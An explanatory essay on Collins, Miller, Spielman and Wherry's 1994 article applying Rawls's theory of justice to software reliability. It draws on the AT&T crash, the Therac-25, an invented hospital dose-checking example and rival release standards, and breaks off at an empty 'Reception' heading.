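# "How Good Is Good Enough?" by Collins, Miller, Spielman and Wherry: a Rawlsian ethics of software reliability

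## Why software is released with faults, and what Rawls's theory offers

"How Good Is Good Enough? An Ethical Analysis of Software Construction and Use" is a 1994 article on the ethics of making, selling and using imperfect software. W. Robert Collins, Keith W. Miller, Bethany Spielman and Phillip Wherry published it in the January issue of *Communications of the ACM* (volume 37, number 1, pages 81 to 91), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They assume that software will contain errors, and ask when to release a program and how to protect people from the errors still in it. They draw on John Rawls to help answer both questions. Rawls, an American political philosopher, asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it.

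The mix of subjects fits the authors' backgrounds. Miller is a computer scientist who had already published on the statistics of software testing. He later held a chair at the University of Missouri–St. Louis and co-edited a computer ethics anthology, *Ethics of Information Technologies* (2016), with Taddeo. Spielman works in law and bioethics. Her SIU School of Medicine staff page, *Bethany Spielman, JD, PhD, MHA*, lists her as a professor of medical humanities with a second appointment in law. The article's 29 references are just as mixed. Seven are court decisions, and *A Theory of Justice* is listed between an article on evaluating safety-critical software and a ruling of the US tax authority.

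### Correctness, reliability and safety

It is hard to remove every error from a program before selling it, partly because "error" covers several things. Programmers work from a specification, a written statement of what the program should do, and a program is correct when it does what its specification requires. But people write specifications, often before anybody has used the program, and they leave things out. A hospital's dosing program can match its specification exactly while the specification sets no upper limit on the dose. Collins and colleagues point out that even a perfect program with a perfect specification leaves room for error, because its users may operate it wrongly.

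Reliability is the probability that software runs without failure for a given time, or a given number of uses, under stated conditions. Unlike correctness, it comes in degrees and depends on how people use the program. A calendar program that mishandles 29 February is always incorrect, but its users can go years without seeing it fail.

Safety is a separate property, meaning freedom from unacceptable harm. A railway signal that keeps failing to red is unreliable, but it fails safely because the trains stop. A radiation machine that delivers exactly the dose typed in, year after year, is very reliable, but it is unsafe if it accepts a typing mistake that kills the patient. Extra work on a program can therefore make it more reliable without making it safer, and a provider who calls a program "good enough" has not said which of these properties it has enough of.

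### How much testing can show

Testers can't try every input a program might receive. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly six centuries. Testers instead run the program on a sample of inputs drawn to roughly match real use, count the failures, and infer how often it will fail in service. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) used this kind of inference and described the testing of reliability and trustworthiness as one of the most controversial issues in the technology of its day.

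The arithmetic for the best possible case, in which every test passes, is short. Suppose the program fails on a randomly drawn use with probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To be confident to degree C that the true failure probability is below p, the tester needs N large enough that a program as bad as p would get through all the tests with probability no greater than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − C gives

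N ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, N comes to about 4,603. For small p the answer is close to 4.6 divided by p, so each tenfold improvement in the claim costs ten times as many tests. (Settling for 95% confidence helps less than one might hope: the figure is still about 3 divided by p.)

*Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* grew out of discussions about a nuclear reactor's software-based primary protection system, whose design required a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, or one in 1,000. The regulator based licensing on qualitative arguments, and the utility volunteered a statistical demonstration as well. Such a demonstration takes a few thousand simulated emergencies, which is a lot of work but feasible for a utility. Designers of life-critical systems have at times wanted something closer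 to one failure in a billion, which would take 4.6 billion failure-free tests to demonstrate. If each test were a one-hour flight, the testing would last about 525,000 years.

The formula also makes assumptions that favour the tester. It assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use, which nobody can guarantee for a new product or for customers who find new uses for an old one. It also assumes that someone can recognise a wrong answer. If test number 4,000 fails and the programmers repair the fault, they have a different program, and strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. The 99% means that a program with a failure probability of p or worse would produce such a clean run at most one time in a hundred, which is a weaker claim than "this program is 99% certain to be fine".

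### The AT&T failure of January 1990

Collins and colleagues take their example from the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose long-distance network broke down on 15 January 1990. *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper with a careful account of the code, gives the company's share of US long-distance traffic at the time as more than 70%. The network ran on 114 large computerised switches, and AT&T had designed it so that no single switch could bring it down.

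In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into all 114 of its switches. Larry Seese, the company's director of technology development, explained the change to a trade magazine, and Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reproduces his account. Under the old system, a switch returning to service sent its neighbours a message, and they double-checked. The new system was quicker because the switch started sending calls again without a message, and its neighbours treated the first call as the sign that it had recovered.

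It also contained a fault. At about 2:25 in the afternoon, equipment attached to the New York switch developed a problem, and the switch stopped taking calls for four to six seconds while it reset. When it began sending calls again, a neighbouring switch received the first and started to update its records. If a second call arrived during the update (within ten milliseconds, in Burke's account), the neighbouring switch's software failed, and the switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. A few seconds later it recovered and began sending calls of its own, which caused the same failure in other switches.

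Burke traces the fault to one line. The programmers had written the recovery routine in C, where the instruction "break" makes the program leave the nearest enclosing loop or "switch" block (a list of cases, unrelated to telephone switches). Someone had placed a "break" inside an "if" clause within a "switch" block. The program left the whole block, when it should have left only the "if" clause and gone on to process the incoming message. As a result, it skipped the processing and overwrote data it needed.

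Engineers stopped the chain reaction by cutting the number of messages between switches, and restored full service by 11:30 that night. Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that about half of the network's long-distance calls did not connect for much of the disruption. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the disruption lasted about nine hours.

Estimates of the number of lost calls differ. The writer Bruce Sterling, in *Crashing The System*, gives some seventy million, and Burke gives over fifty million. By the figures in AT&T's question-and-answer sheet for employees, preserved in messages to an online telephone digest (Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues, 1990), the network handled 148 million calls that day and completed 83 million, which leaves 65 million. But some 25 to 30 million calls also fail to go through on a typical business day, mostly for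 ordinary reasons such as a busy line, so the failure itself probably accounts for about 35 to 40 million. That figure counts attempts, so it includes a hotel guest who redialled six times as six calls.

Layers of testing and a month of live service, including the Christmas rush, did not expose the fault in the new software. It appeared only when two messages arrived milliseconds apart, just after a neighbouring switch had recovered. Having 114 switches, each with a duplicate processor, helped little because they all ran the same code and so had the same weakness.

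### Who bore the loss

Airlines, hotels and telemarketing firms lost a day's business. Early in the day, AT&T's operators also refused to give callers the access codes for rival carriers, a policy the company later reversed. According to the sheet in Tamkin and colleagues, AT&T owed its customers nothing for their losses. But the company promised to honour its service guarantee on toll-free 800 numbers and planned a day of discounted calling.

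Telephone companies had their own federal regulator, but sellers of ordinary software could get much the same protection from liability by contract. Levy and Bell (1990) explain how in *Software Product Liability*, a guide for software vendors that Collins and colleagues cite. The seller's obligations depended largely on whether a court regarded a program as a good or a service. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the US law governing sales of goods, a sale includes certain promises unless the seller excludes them: that the product is fit for its ordinary purpose and, where the seller knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment, that it suits the buyer's particular purpose. Mass-market programs tended to count as goods and custom-written ones as services. Commentators disagreed about where to draw the line, though Rodau (1988), in *Computer Software Contracts*, found the few court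 decisions generally consistent.

Sellers could then disclaim those promises. Courts generally upheld a disclaimer if it was conspicuous and not grossly one-sided, though Levy and Bell questioned how well licences packed inside shrink-wrapped boxes would hold up. Sellers could also limit what they owed. One company sought $186,000 for lost customers, staff time and other costs of a defective system, but a clause in its contract limited its remedy to repairing or replacing the faulty parts.

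The law did not always favor sellers. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil*, which Collins and colleagues also cite, an Indiana court treated a custom accounting system as a service. It compared the customer to a client seeking a lawyer's advice rather than to someone buying "seed corn, soap, or cam shafts", and expected programmers to show the ordinary skill of their trade. The tax ruling in the reference list went further, holding a programmer responsible as a tax preparer after an out-of-date program produced a wrong return.

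A disclaimer did little to stop an injured person outside the contract from suing, since that person had never agreed to it. But they had to prove negligence, which was difficult and expensive, and could usually recover only for bodily injury or damage to property. Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was, but courts were reluctant to apply this rule to software at all. Someone who had merely lost money because of another firm's faulty program would often get nothing. So the law of 1990 left much of the division of losses to the contract, which the stronger party had usually drafted. Rawls's theory can help us judge whether that division was fair.

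### What Rawls's theory offers

Rawls thought of a society as a scheme of cooperation whose members also have conflicting interests, because everyone gains from working together but would like a larger share of the gains. If people argue about the rules while knowing who they are, each will favour the rules that suit them. For example, a software vendor will argue for disclaimers and a hospital against them.

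His remedy is a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the basic rules of their society together from behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know what place they will have in that society, including their wealth, talents and religion, but they do know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work. Rawls argued that whatever rules they agree on will be fair, because nobody can tailor them to their own case.

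Rawls thought they would agree on two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties and takes priority over the second. The second allows inequalities in wealth and position only if they are attached to jobs and offices open to all on fair terms, and only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, the people worst placed under the arrangement. This last requirement, called the difference principle, would let a surgeon earn ten times what a porter earns if that arrangement left the worst-placed people better off than any alternative would.

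Rawls's argument for this relies partly on a rule of choice called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. An invented example shows how this differs from choosing the highest average. Suppose a hundred people must choose between two rules for releasing software. Under the lax rule, programs come out early and cheaply, so 99 people gain 10 units each and one person, whom a fault injures, loses 50. Under the strict rule, 99 people gain 6 each and one loses 5. The average is 9.4 under the lax rule and 5.89 under the strict one, so someone who wants the highest average picks the lax rule. Someone who follows maximin compares −50 with −5 and picks the strict one.

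Rawls thought this rule reasonable under special conditions: the choosers have no sound basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options include outcomes they could hardly accept. He believed that the original position meets these conditions, because the choice affects their whole lives and the veil hides even the odds of ending up in one position or another. He did not propose the rule for daily life, where it would be far too cautious and would keep people from even crossing a road.

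Rawls wrote about constitutions and economic systems, which are much larger than a software licence, but Collins and colleagues apply his method to four parties whom software brings together and give three principles for dealings among them. The method fits because all of these people gain from having the software but disagree about how long to test it and who pays when it fails. Someone choosing rules for them behind the veil would know that programs contain faults, and that 4,603 tests without a failure support a claim of one failure in 1,000 uses and little more. They would not know whether they were going to sell the program or lie under the machine it controls.

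## The four parties, the three principles and the duties that follow

Reconstructed as a chain of premises, the argument of Collins and colleagues runs roughly like this:

1. Released software contains faults, and testing can only put a rough limit on how often they will cause failures.
2. Providers, buyers, users and outsiders all gain from having software, but their interests conflict over how much care to take and who should bear the losses.
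3. Rules for people in that position are fair if they would accept them without knowing which role they were going to have.
4. People choosing in this way would protect whoever is worst placed, limit the risks that one person may impose on another, and insist on decisions that the decision-maker could defend in public.
5. So a program is good enough to release when the people responsible for it have kept to those rules, even though it still contains faults.

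On this argument, no single failure rate makes all software good enough. One failure in 1,000 uses might be fine for a card game but appalling for a ventilator. This fits Taddeo (2016), who, in *Ethics and Information Technologies*, an introduction co-written with Miller, describes "How Good Is Good Enough?" as exploring how to act professionally when high software quality is hard to measure and attain. The fourth premise needs the most support because it applies Rawls's reasoning about whole societies to things like word processors.

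### Who the parties are

The provider makes or supplies the software, and may be a manufacturer or a single programmer. The buyer acquires it but may never use it. The user operates it. Collins and colleagues' examples of users include a secretary with a word processor, engineers in a nuclear power plant, a pilot whose controls work through a computer, and a programmer using a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run). The fourth party, the penumbra, consists of people whom the software affects although they don't make, buy or operate it, such as the pilot's passengers or the families living near the power plant.

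*Software Reliability* (2006), a set of course slides from George Washington University, lists the provider, the user and the penumbra but omits the buyer. It describes the penumbra as "all stakeholders", which is too broad because providers and users are stakeholders too. The buyer should also be listed separately, because the buyer and the user can be different people. In a hospital, for example, managers choose a program and nurses work with it, and the program can suit one group but not the other.

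People hold these roles only in relation to a particular program. A programmer who uses a compiler is also the provider of the programs compiled with it. If a fault in the compiler corrupts a new program, the compiler's provider has wronged the programmer, who is now the provider of a faulty program. A company can also hold several roles at once, as AT&T did when it made, paid for and ran the software that brought down its network.

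### What each party knows and stands to lose

The roles were much more separate in the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold eleven of the machines, according to the George Washington slides. *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007) reports that the Therac-25 killed three patients and seriously injured three more between 1985 and 1987.

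The manufacturer was in the best position to know about the risk. Its engineers had written the software and left out the backup hardware safety mechanisms of earlier models. It controlled the design and the repairs, and stood to lose money and its reputation. The hospitals, as buyers, knew their staff and patients and could take a machine out of use, but had little means of checking the code. Loui and Miller argue that the operators can't be blamed, even though they started each treatment and the machine could go wrong if they typed corrections too quickly, because they followed standard procedures and the information on their screens was cryptic and misleading. The patients could accept or refuse treatment but knew nothing about the software their lives depended on.

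An ordinary sale does little to correct this, because the patient takes no part in it. In the computer ethics textbook *A Gift of Fire*, Baase observes that the victims of bad professional work are often not the customers, and have no direct say in choosing the product or deciding how safe it should be.

To see why that matters, suppose another month of testing would cost a vendor $100,000, and would save the hospital $60,000 in disruption and its patients $90,000 worth of injury. The total benefit is $150,000, so the testing should go ahead. But a hospital looking only at its own costs will pay no more than $60,000 for it, so the vendor ships the program without the extra testing. Lawsuits and the hospital's concern for its patients will lead the hospital and vendor to take some of the patients' $90,000 into account, though probably not all of it.

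Users can also be left out of the bargain. Sher (2013), in *Setting the Stage for a Software Liability Discussion*, points out that vendors license most software instead of selling it, so some lawyers doubt that the law on sales of goods covers many of these transactions. Sher adds that an end-user licence agreement with the usual disclaimers can leave the provider with no practical liability to the user.

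### Choosing the rules without knowing one's role

Now suppose that the vendor, the hospital manager, the nurse and the patient must agree on rules for such software before any of them learns which role they will have. Anyone who proposes skipping the extra month of testing may turn out to be the patient, so everyone must take the $90,000 into account. They would want the extra month and then have to agree on how to share its cost, perhaps through a higher price.

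The choosers behind the veil would not put safety above everything else, however, because patients also lose if a useful program arrives ten years late or costs more than their hospital can pay. The George Washington slides include an early example of a severe rule, the Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder if a badly built house fell and killed its owner. Anyone who might turn out to be a programmer would reject such a rule, and so would a sensible patient, because hardly anyone would write medical software under it. The choosers would also reject a licence that disclaims all liability, since any of them could be the person left without a remedy. Many rules lie between these extremes, and the veil alone doesn't determine the right number of tests.

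It gives clearer guidance about information. Three of the four parties depend on the provider to learn about a program's faults, so people who did not know their role would want a rule requiring providers to disclose those faults.

The veil has to hide which patient a person will be, as well as which of the four roles they will have. A rule that works well for the average patient can be terrible for a particular kind of patient, even though both belong to the penumbra.

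### The three principles

The George Washington slides list three "general principles" under Rawls's name: least advantaged, risking harm, and publicity test. The slides do not cite the 1994 article, but they have the same title and use its unusual word "penumbra", so they very probably draw on it. They only name the principles, so what each one requires has to be inferred from Rawls's theory and the situation of the four parties, and other readings are possible.

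"Least advantaged" recalls Rawls's difference principle. Applied to software, the principle would bar a provider from releasing a program that leaves the least advantaged people worse off than they were without it, however much everyone else gains. Someone behind the veil might be one of those people, and other customers' savings would do little to make up for the loss. A bank would break this rule if it closed its branches and moved its customers to an app that blind people could not use.

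It is difficult to decide who the least advantaged are. Rawls measured advantage mainly by goods that are useful whatever a person wants from life, such as income and opportunities. This measure works for comparing economic systems, but it is little help in identifying who is in most danger in a radiation room, where a rich patient and a poor one can receive the same overdose.

"Risking harm" means exposing people to danger, before anyone gets hurt. People who did not know their role would hesitate to let others risk their safety, especially for gains they might never share. So a provider should not add to the risk of serious harm that people already face. The rule matters most where conditions are already dangerous, because a small fault there can kill someone.

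The slides mention a recall that is a good test of this principle. In 1998 General Motors recalled nearly a million cars because their air bags could go off without warning, after complaints of 10 crashes and 53 injuries. The remedy was to reprogram the air bag computer, whose software had added a new risk of injury to a device meant to protect people. Under this principle, a manufacturer that knew of the fault could not justify leaving it in place by arguing that air bags save lives overall. It also could not excuse itself because no one had been hurt yet, since Loui and Miller hold that recklessness is no less blameworthy when it happens to do no damage.

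Taken literally, a ban on adding any risk to anyone would rule out all software, since every program can fail. The principle needs a threshold below which a risk is too small to count. It also needs a baseline for comparison, because a new air bag may be safer than no air bag but more dangerous than last year's model.

A decision passes the publicity test if the decision-maker could defend it openly to everyone it affects. This rules out decisions that work only if some of those people don't know about them. A vendor fails the test if it keeps a list of known faults and tells its sales staff not to mention them. Rawls similarly required people to choose principles of justice on the understanding that everyone would know them. Teachers of engineering ethics also use the name for a question about character: would I want people to know me as the kind of person who does this?

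It is less clear what counts as a successful defence. The parents of an injured child may reject every explanation, including a good one. If the test is instead what they could reasonably accept, someone has to decide what is reasonable, and will have to rely largely on the other two principles to do so.

### A constructed example: software that checks doses

An invented hospital treats 9,000 adults and 1,000 newborns a year and is considering a program that checks drug doses. Assume that all the harms are equally serious and that the hospital knows these figures in advance.

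| Option | Adults harmed | Newborns harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 48 (0.53%) | 2 (0.2%) | 50 |
| Software for everyone | 20 (0.22%) | 10 (1%) | 30 |
| Software for adults only | 20 (0.22%) | 2 (0.2%) | 22 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that using the program for everyone cuts harm by 40%, even though doing so makes the newborns' risk five times as high.

The least advantaged might be the group at the greatest risk under each option. That group is adults if the hospital doesn't use the software (0.53%) or uses it only for adults (0.22%), and newborns if it uses the software for everyone (1%). Using it only for adults is therefore the best option, and using it for everyone is the worst. Newborns might instead count as the least advantaged under every option, because they are fragile and can't speak for themselves. Using the software for everyone is still the worst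 option then. The other two options are equally safe for newborns, so the benefit to adults breaks the tie in favour of using it only for adults.

Applying the principle requires comparing people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. If we look for the worst-off individual after the event instead, the three options tie, because under every option that person is a patient who came to harm.

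The rule against risking harm also excludes using the software for everyone, which harms eight more newborns a year. It permits using the software only for adults, since neither group's risk rises. But it also permits having no software, because it forbids adding risk without requiring anyone to remove it. Without the software, 28 more adults a year come to harm that the hospital could have prevented.

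Under the publicity test, a hospital that used the software for everyone would have to tell parents that it had raised their baby's risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, when an adults-only rule would have avoided this without making any adult worse off. That would be hard to defend. A hospital with no software would need a strong explanation for the 28 adults, such as a price that meant closing a ward. A hospital that used the software only for adults could defend its choice to both the parents and the adults.

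That option also has the lowest total and makes neither group worse off, so a hospital could choose it without appealing to Rawls. But the principles give a reason to count newborns separately. A hospital that looked only at the fall from 50 to 30 might never have considered limiting the software to adults.

The principles make more difference if the program cannot tell adults from newborns, and the hospital must use it for everyone or not at all. Each year, eight more babies would be harmed with the program, and 28 more adults would be harmed without it. Minimising the total number harmed favours using it. The first two principles favour doing without it, even though 20 more people would be harmed overall. The publicity test does not clearly favour either choice, because the hospital would have to face either the babies' parents or the adults' families.

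The principles can also conflict. Suppose the hospital adopts the adults-only rule, but busy staff run one newborn in ten through the program by mistake. The newborns' average risk rises from 0.2% to 0.28%. That is still about half the risk adults face without the software, so concern for the group at greatest risk still supports using the software, but a strict ban on adding risk now forbids it. The hospital could relax the ban or find a way to stop the mistakes.

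### Who owes what to whom

Responsibility for stopping them might fall to the vendor, who could build in an age check, to the hospital, which could keep the program off the newborn ward, or to the nurses. Miller wrote about the provider's share of such duties in several later works. In *Influences on and incentives for increasing software reliability*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2006) argue that developers have an ethical responsibility to strive for reliable software. They base this responsibility on engineering's long tradition of serving the public good and on the professional relationship between developers and users. Loui and Miller ask developers to make software with due diligence and to be as candid as possible about known and unknown faults.

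In *Software informed consent*, Miller (1998) proposes a specific form of candour as an alternative to selling software "as is" or with a total guarantee. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors explain the risks of a treatment before a patient agrees to it. As Loui and Miller describe it, developers should explain the risks in terms their customers can understand, including how likely the known faults are and how likely it is that undiscovered ones remain. The vendor of the dose checker might say that it had passed 4,603 tests on adult cases without a failure, but that nobody had tested it on newborns. A hospital told this would probably not use it on the newborn ward.

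The analogy with medicine is weaker than it looks, however, because a patient who consents to surgery accepts a personal risk, while a hospital that consents to a program accepts a risk largely on behalf of its patients. If no one behind the veil knows who will be the patient, the buyer must have duties too. The hospital should tell the vendor which patients it treats, train its nurses and pass on the warnings to them, and count the harm to each group so that it can stop using the program if one of them suffers. Nurses should keep within the program's stated limits and report odd behaviour. The Therac-25 operators' experience suggests that users' duties can't extend much beyond what they can learn from their training and the screen. Patients owe very little beyond honest answers about things like allergies, because they control almost nothing.

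The division of duties depends on the product. A driver may not know that the car's antilock brakes contain software, and cannot maintain it, so nearly all the duties fall on the manufacturer. A company that selects, configures and runs its own accounting system takes on many more duties than the driver does.

No party can discharge its duty by pointing to someone else's. Loui and Miller distinguish moral responsibility from causal and legal responsibility, which tend to fall on one party alone. People can share moral responsibility without any of them having less of it. An engineer who notices a dangerous flaw must therefore report it even if checking for such flaws is another person's job. Likewise, a vendor who has warned the hospital about newborns still has a reason to build the age check, and the hospital has a reason to keep the program off the ward even if the vendor has promised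 to build the check.

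## Objections, rival standards and the paper's reception

The first premise of Collins and colleagues' argument relies on the limits of testing, but testing isn't the only way to check a program. A computer follows exact rules, so people can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will meet its specification for every possible input. Programmers call such techniques formal methods. In *When Formal Systems Kill*, Abramson and Pike (2011) ask when using them is a moral duty.

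### Proof instead of testing

A single proof covers every input, so it avoids the arithmetic that makes testing so slow. Abramson and Pike mention automatic techniques that can handle systems with well over 10²⁰ possible states.

They also explain why few programmers used such proofs in 2011. Requirements are hard to state exactly. Someone who orders a device that multiplies two numbers may not have decided what it should do when the answer is too big to store. Programs are also huge (they give an estimate of a billion lines of code for the Airbus A380), and a tiny change can affect how the whole program behaves. Engineers can build a wing to bear one and a half times the expected load, but they can't calculate a similar safety margin for a program.

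Even a valid proof depends on assumptions about the hardware and its surroundings, and it shows only that the program matches its specification. Don Gotterbarn describes a fatal example in an article that Weckert (2007) reprinted in the anthology *Computer Ethics*. A programmer wrote software that accurately moved a large X-ray device to fixed heights above a table. A technician told a patient to get off the table and then set the device to table height. The patient had not heard, and died between the device and the table. Proving the program correct would probably not have revealed the problem.

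The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, that nobody can rule out harm by checking code alone. Collins and colleagues knew about formal methods, since their reference list includes two articles on them from 1990. But a provider can't tell from the three principles when to use them. A ventilator maker might run thousands of tests, tell the hospital exactly what it tested, and make no patient less safe than before. It would seem to satisfy all three principles. Abramson and Pike ask whether it would also have a duty to prove, say, that the air pressure can never exceed a safe limit. They leave others to work out the threshold for requiring such a proof, though someone behind the veil would presumably want one once it was cheap enough.

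### Applying Rawls to a single sale

Rawls designed his principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, economy and other main institutions, and warned that they might not suit private associations. People are born into a basic structure and can hardly leave it, whereas a customer can usually buy a different word processor. Rawls also expected institutions such as taxation to keep the overall distribution fair, so that individuals could buy and sell without having to apply the difference principle to each deal and work out how it affected the worst off.

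A defender of Collins and colleagues can reply that they need Rawls's method more than his exact principles. Rawls himself used the original position to derive duties for individuals, including a duty not to harm or injure others, and the rule against risking harm looks more like that duty than like the difference principle. The customer's freedom to shop elsewhere also does not help people in the penumbra, such as a patient treated with a radiation machine, who did not choose its software any more than she chose her country's constitution.

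This reply works better for general rules than for individual decisions. Contract and liability law are plausibly part of the basic structure, so Rawls's theory can bear directly on whether courts should enforce a blanket disclaimer. It is less help to a vendor deciding whether to ship. If every competitor ignores the ideal rules, a vendor that follows them may go out of business, and choosing rules for everybody does not settle what one person should do when nobody else obeys them.

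The argument also assumes that everyone gains from having the software. A warehouse worker whose employer buys a program to time her toilet breaks may gain nothing. But the argument doesn't need this assumption, as long as she is still one of the parties behind the veil of ignorance.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls did. He accepted that fair rules are the ones people would choose without knowing their own position, but denied that they would concentrate on the worst outcome. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. One of his examples is a New Yorker who must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago, which would mean taking a flight that might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should stay, however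 small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone, and choose the rule with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability).

In the hospital example, this means treating yourself as equally likely to be any of the 10,000 patients. If the hospital must use the dose-checking program for everyone or not at all, your risk of harm is 0.5% without it and 0.3% with it, so you should accept it. Maximin, applied to groups, still rejects it because of the newborns' 1% risk.

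Refusing the software looks worse if it would prevent more injuries. Suppose a new version prevented all 48 injuries to adults but harmed six newborns a year, up from two without software. Total injuries would fall from 50 to six. But the newborns' risk would be 0.6%, still above the 0.53% that adults face without software, so this version would also fail the maximin test.

Expected utility favours the program if all harms are equally serious, but not if harm to newborns is sufficiently worse than harm to adults. If harm to a newborn counts w times as much as harm to an adult, the yearly harm is 48 + 2w without the original program and 20 + 10w with it, so the program does more harm overall once w exceeds 3.5. If a typical overdose takes 20 years of life from an adult and 80 from a newborn, w is 4, and Harsanyi's method also rules out the program.

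Rawls had a reply available from the year before Harsanyi's article. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty from maximin as a standard of fair distribution, and defended the standard without relying on the rule. Someone can therefore believe that a hospital should put its worst-off patients first and still agree that it would be silly to turn down the job in Chicago.

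Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, goes further and argues that the disagreement was moral, and that neither side had made a technical mistake about decisions. Harsanyi's equal odds express an ideal of impersonality, in which everybody's gains and losses go into one sum. Rawls left the odds out to model people as autonomous and as owing each other reciprocity. If so, calculating that 0.3% is less than 0.5% can't refute Rawls, and the newborns' parents can still ask why a benefit to adults should make up for a danger to their child.

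That supports concern for the worst off, but it doesn't make it reasonable to reject a program that cuts injuries from 50 to 6. A less strict principle could give the most vulnerable patients extra weight without letting their interests decide every case. If a hospital set w at 4 for this reason, it would reject the original program and accept the better one.

Real hospitals also rarely have such precise figures. Before a program is released, it may be unclear whether it will harm two newborns a year or 20. Rawls's caution depended on not knowing the odds, so it suits a new program better than one with ten years of injury records.

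### Who is worst placed, and compared with what

To protect the worst-placed group, a hospital must decide how to divide its patients into groups. Using the program only for adults lowers their average risk, but it could still harm some of them. Suppose ten of the 9,000 adults have a rare metabolism, and the program raises the number of them harmed each year from one to three. Their risk rises from 10% to 30%, so the option that seemed best for everyone harms the people in most danger. If the hospital divides its patients finely enough, nearly any program will make some group worse off.

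One sensible limit is to count only groups that staff could identify before treatment and treat differently. A hospital can keep a program away from newborns, or from ten patients whose charts record a rare condition, but not from people who have nothing in common except that they will turn out to be unlucky. However, this limit gives vendors an incentive not to study rare conditions, because a vendor that never studies them will never discover whom it has harmed. The limit would therefore have to come with a duty to look for such harm.

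The rule against adding risk has a different problem. It needs a baseline, so two hospitals can get opposite answers purely because of their histories. In a hypothetical case, both hospitals have identical patients, and each must use the original program for everyone or for nobody. One has never used it, and the rule forbids installing it because that would harm eight more newborns a year. The other has used it for years, and the rule forbids removing it because that would harm 28 more adults a year.

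The hospitals could measure every option against care without software. They would get the same answer, but after 20 years nobody may know how well the staff would check doses by hand. Or they could ignore history and compare the available options with one another, as the difference principle does. This removes the need for a baseline but loses much of the rule's appeal, since people seem to have a special complaint against someone who makes them less safe than they were. The veil doesn't obviously favour either solution.

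### Other standards for release

James Bach, a software tester, offered a more practical standard in *Good Enough Quality* (1997). By his standard, a program is good enough when it has sufficient benefits and no critical problems, the benefits sufficiently outweigh the problems, and further improvement would do more harm than good in the circumstances.

The last condition gives programmers a reason to keep working on harmless faults, which the 1994 principles do not. Suppose a word processor sometimes prints page numbers in the wrong font, and a programmer could fix this in an hour. The fault endangers nobody and the vendor has admitted it, so the program satisfies all three principles. By Bach's standard it isn't good enough yet, because so little work would improve it. But Bach's conditions don't separately protect the worst placed or require anyone to disclose faults. A manager could decide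 that the benefits to adults sufficiently outweigh the harm to newborns, and whether that harm is a "critical problem" depends on who is judging.

The philosopher Thomas Powers considers the same decision and rejects two familiar ways of making it. "Do no harm" would require developers to prove their programs correct. When Powers wrote, this was impossible for programs of even moderate complexity, so the rule would prevent the release of many good and reliable programs. Cost-benefit analysis is too permissive. Ford used it in deciding to sell the Pinto, a car notorious for exploding in crashes, and Powers argues that the makers of the Therac-25 could have defended their decisions in the same way. Engineers also learn from it that the sales, marketing and legal departments matter more to success than engineers do.

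Powers prefers a standard taken from Immanuel Kant, under which developers should release imperfect software only under rules that everyone could accept, and should never treat users merely as means. This is close to the publicity test, and Powers compares the Kantian account with a Rawlsian one. The two accounts could still lead to different conclusions about an experimental heart implant that dying patients ask for, knowing that its software may kill them sooner. Read strictly, the rule against risking harm forbids the sale because it adds to the danger these patients already face. A Kantian could allow the sale out of respect for their choice. People behind the veil might well allow it too, which suggests that the rule needs an exception for informed consent.

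These standards are less useful against ordinary carelessness, such as when a programmer breaks no rule but doesn't take enough trouble. A post in Communications of the ACM (2017) suggests judging such work by the ethics of care, a theory that starts from relationships between people rather than duty or justice.

Even carefully built software can injure people, and someone has to bear the loss. Helen Nissenbaum took up this problem in *Computing and Accountability*, which ran just before Collins and colleagues' article in the same 1994 issue. In the essay, which Weckert also reprinted, she worries that programmers treat bugs as natural hazards that nobody has to answer for. Some failures resemble the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose builders had followed the best specifications of their day. Others are more like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched despite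 known weaknesses in its seals. A clear standard of care would help people tell these two kinds of failure apart.

Nissenbaum also proposes strict liability for defective consumer software and for any software that greatly affects society or individuals. Suppose the dose checker's vendor tests it properly and warns the hospital about newborns, but an adult still dies because of a fault that nobody could have foreseen. The vendor followed all three principles, so the program was good enough to release by the 1994 argument. Under Nissenbaum's proposal, the vendor would still have to compensate the family.

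These positions are compatible, since a company can be right to release a program and still owe money when it fails. People behind the veil would probably want this kind of liability, because any of them might belong to that family. They would also have to consider its drawbacks, for instance that a volunteer might withdraw a useful free program for fear of an enormous bill.

*Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, defends strict liability on grounds of justice. It holds that people wrong those who depend on their care if they hand the work to a machine that cannot care, even when the machine is efficient and rarely does harm. If that is right, a provider must pay for the harm no matter how low the failure rate is.

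### Reception

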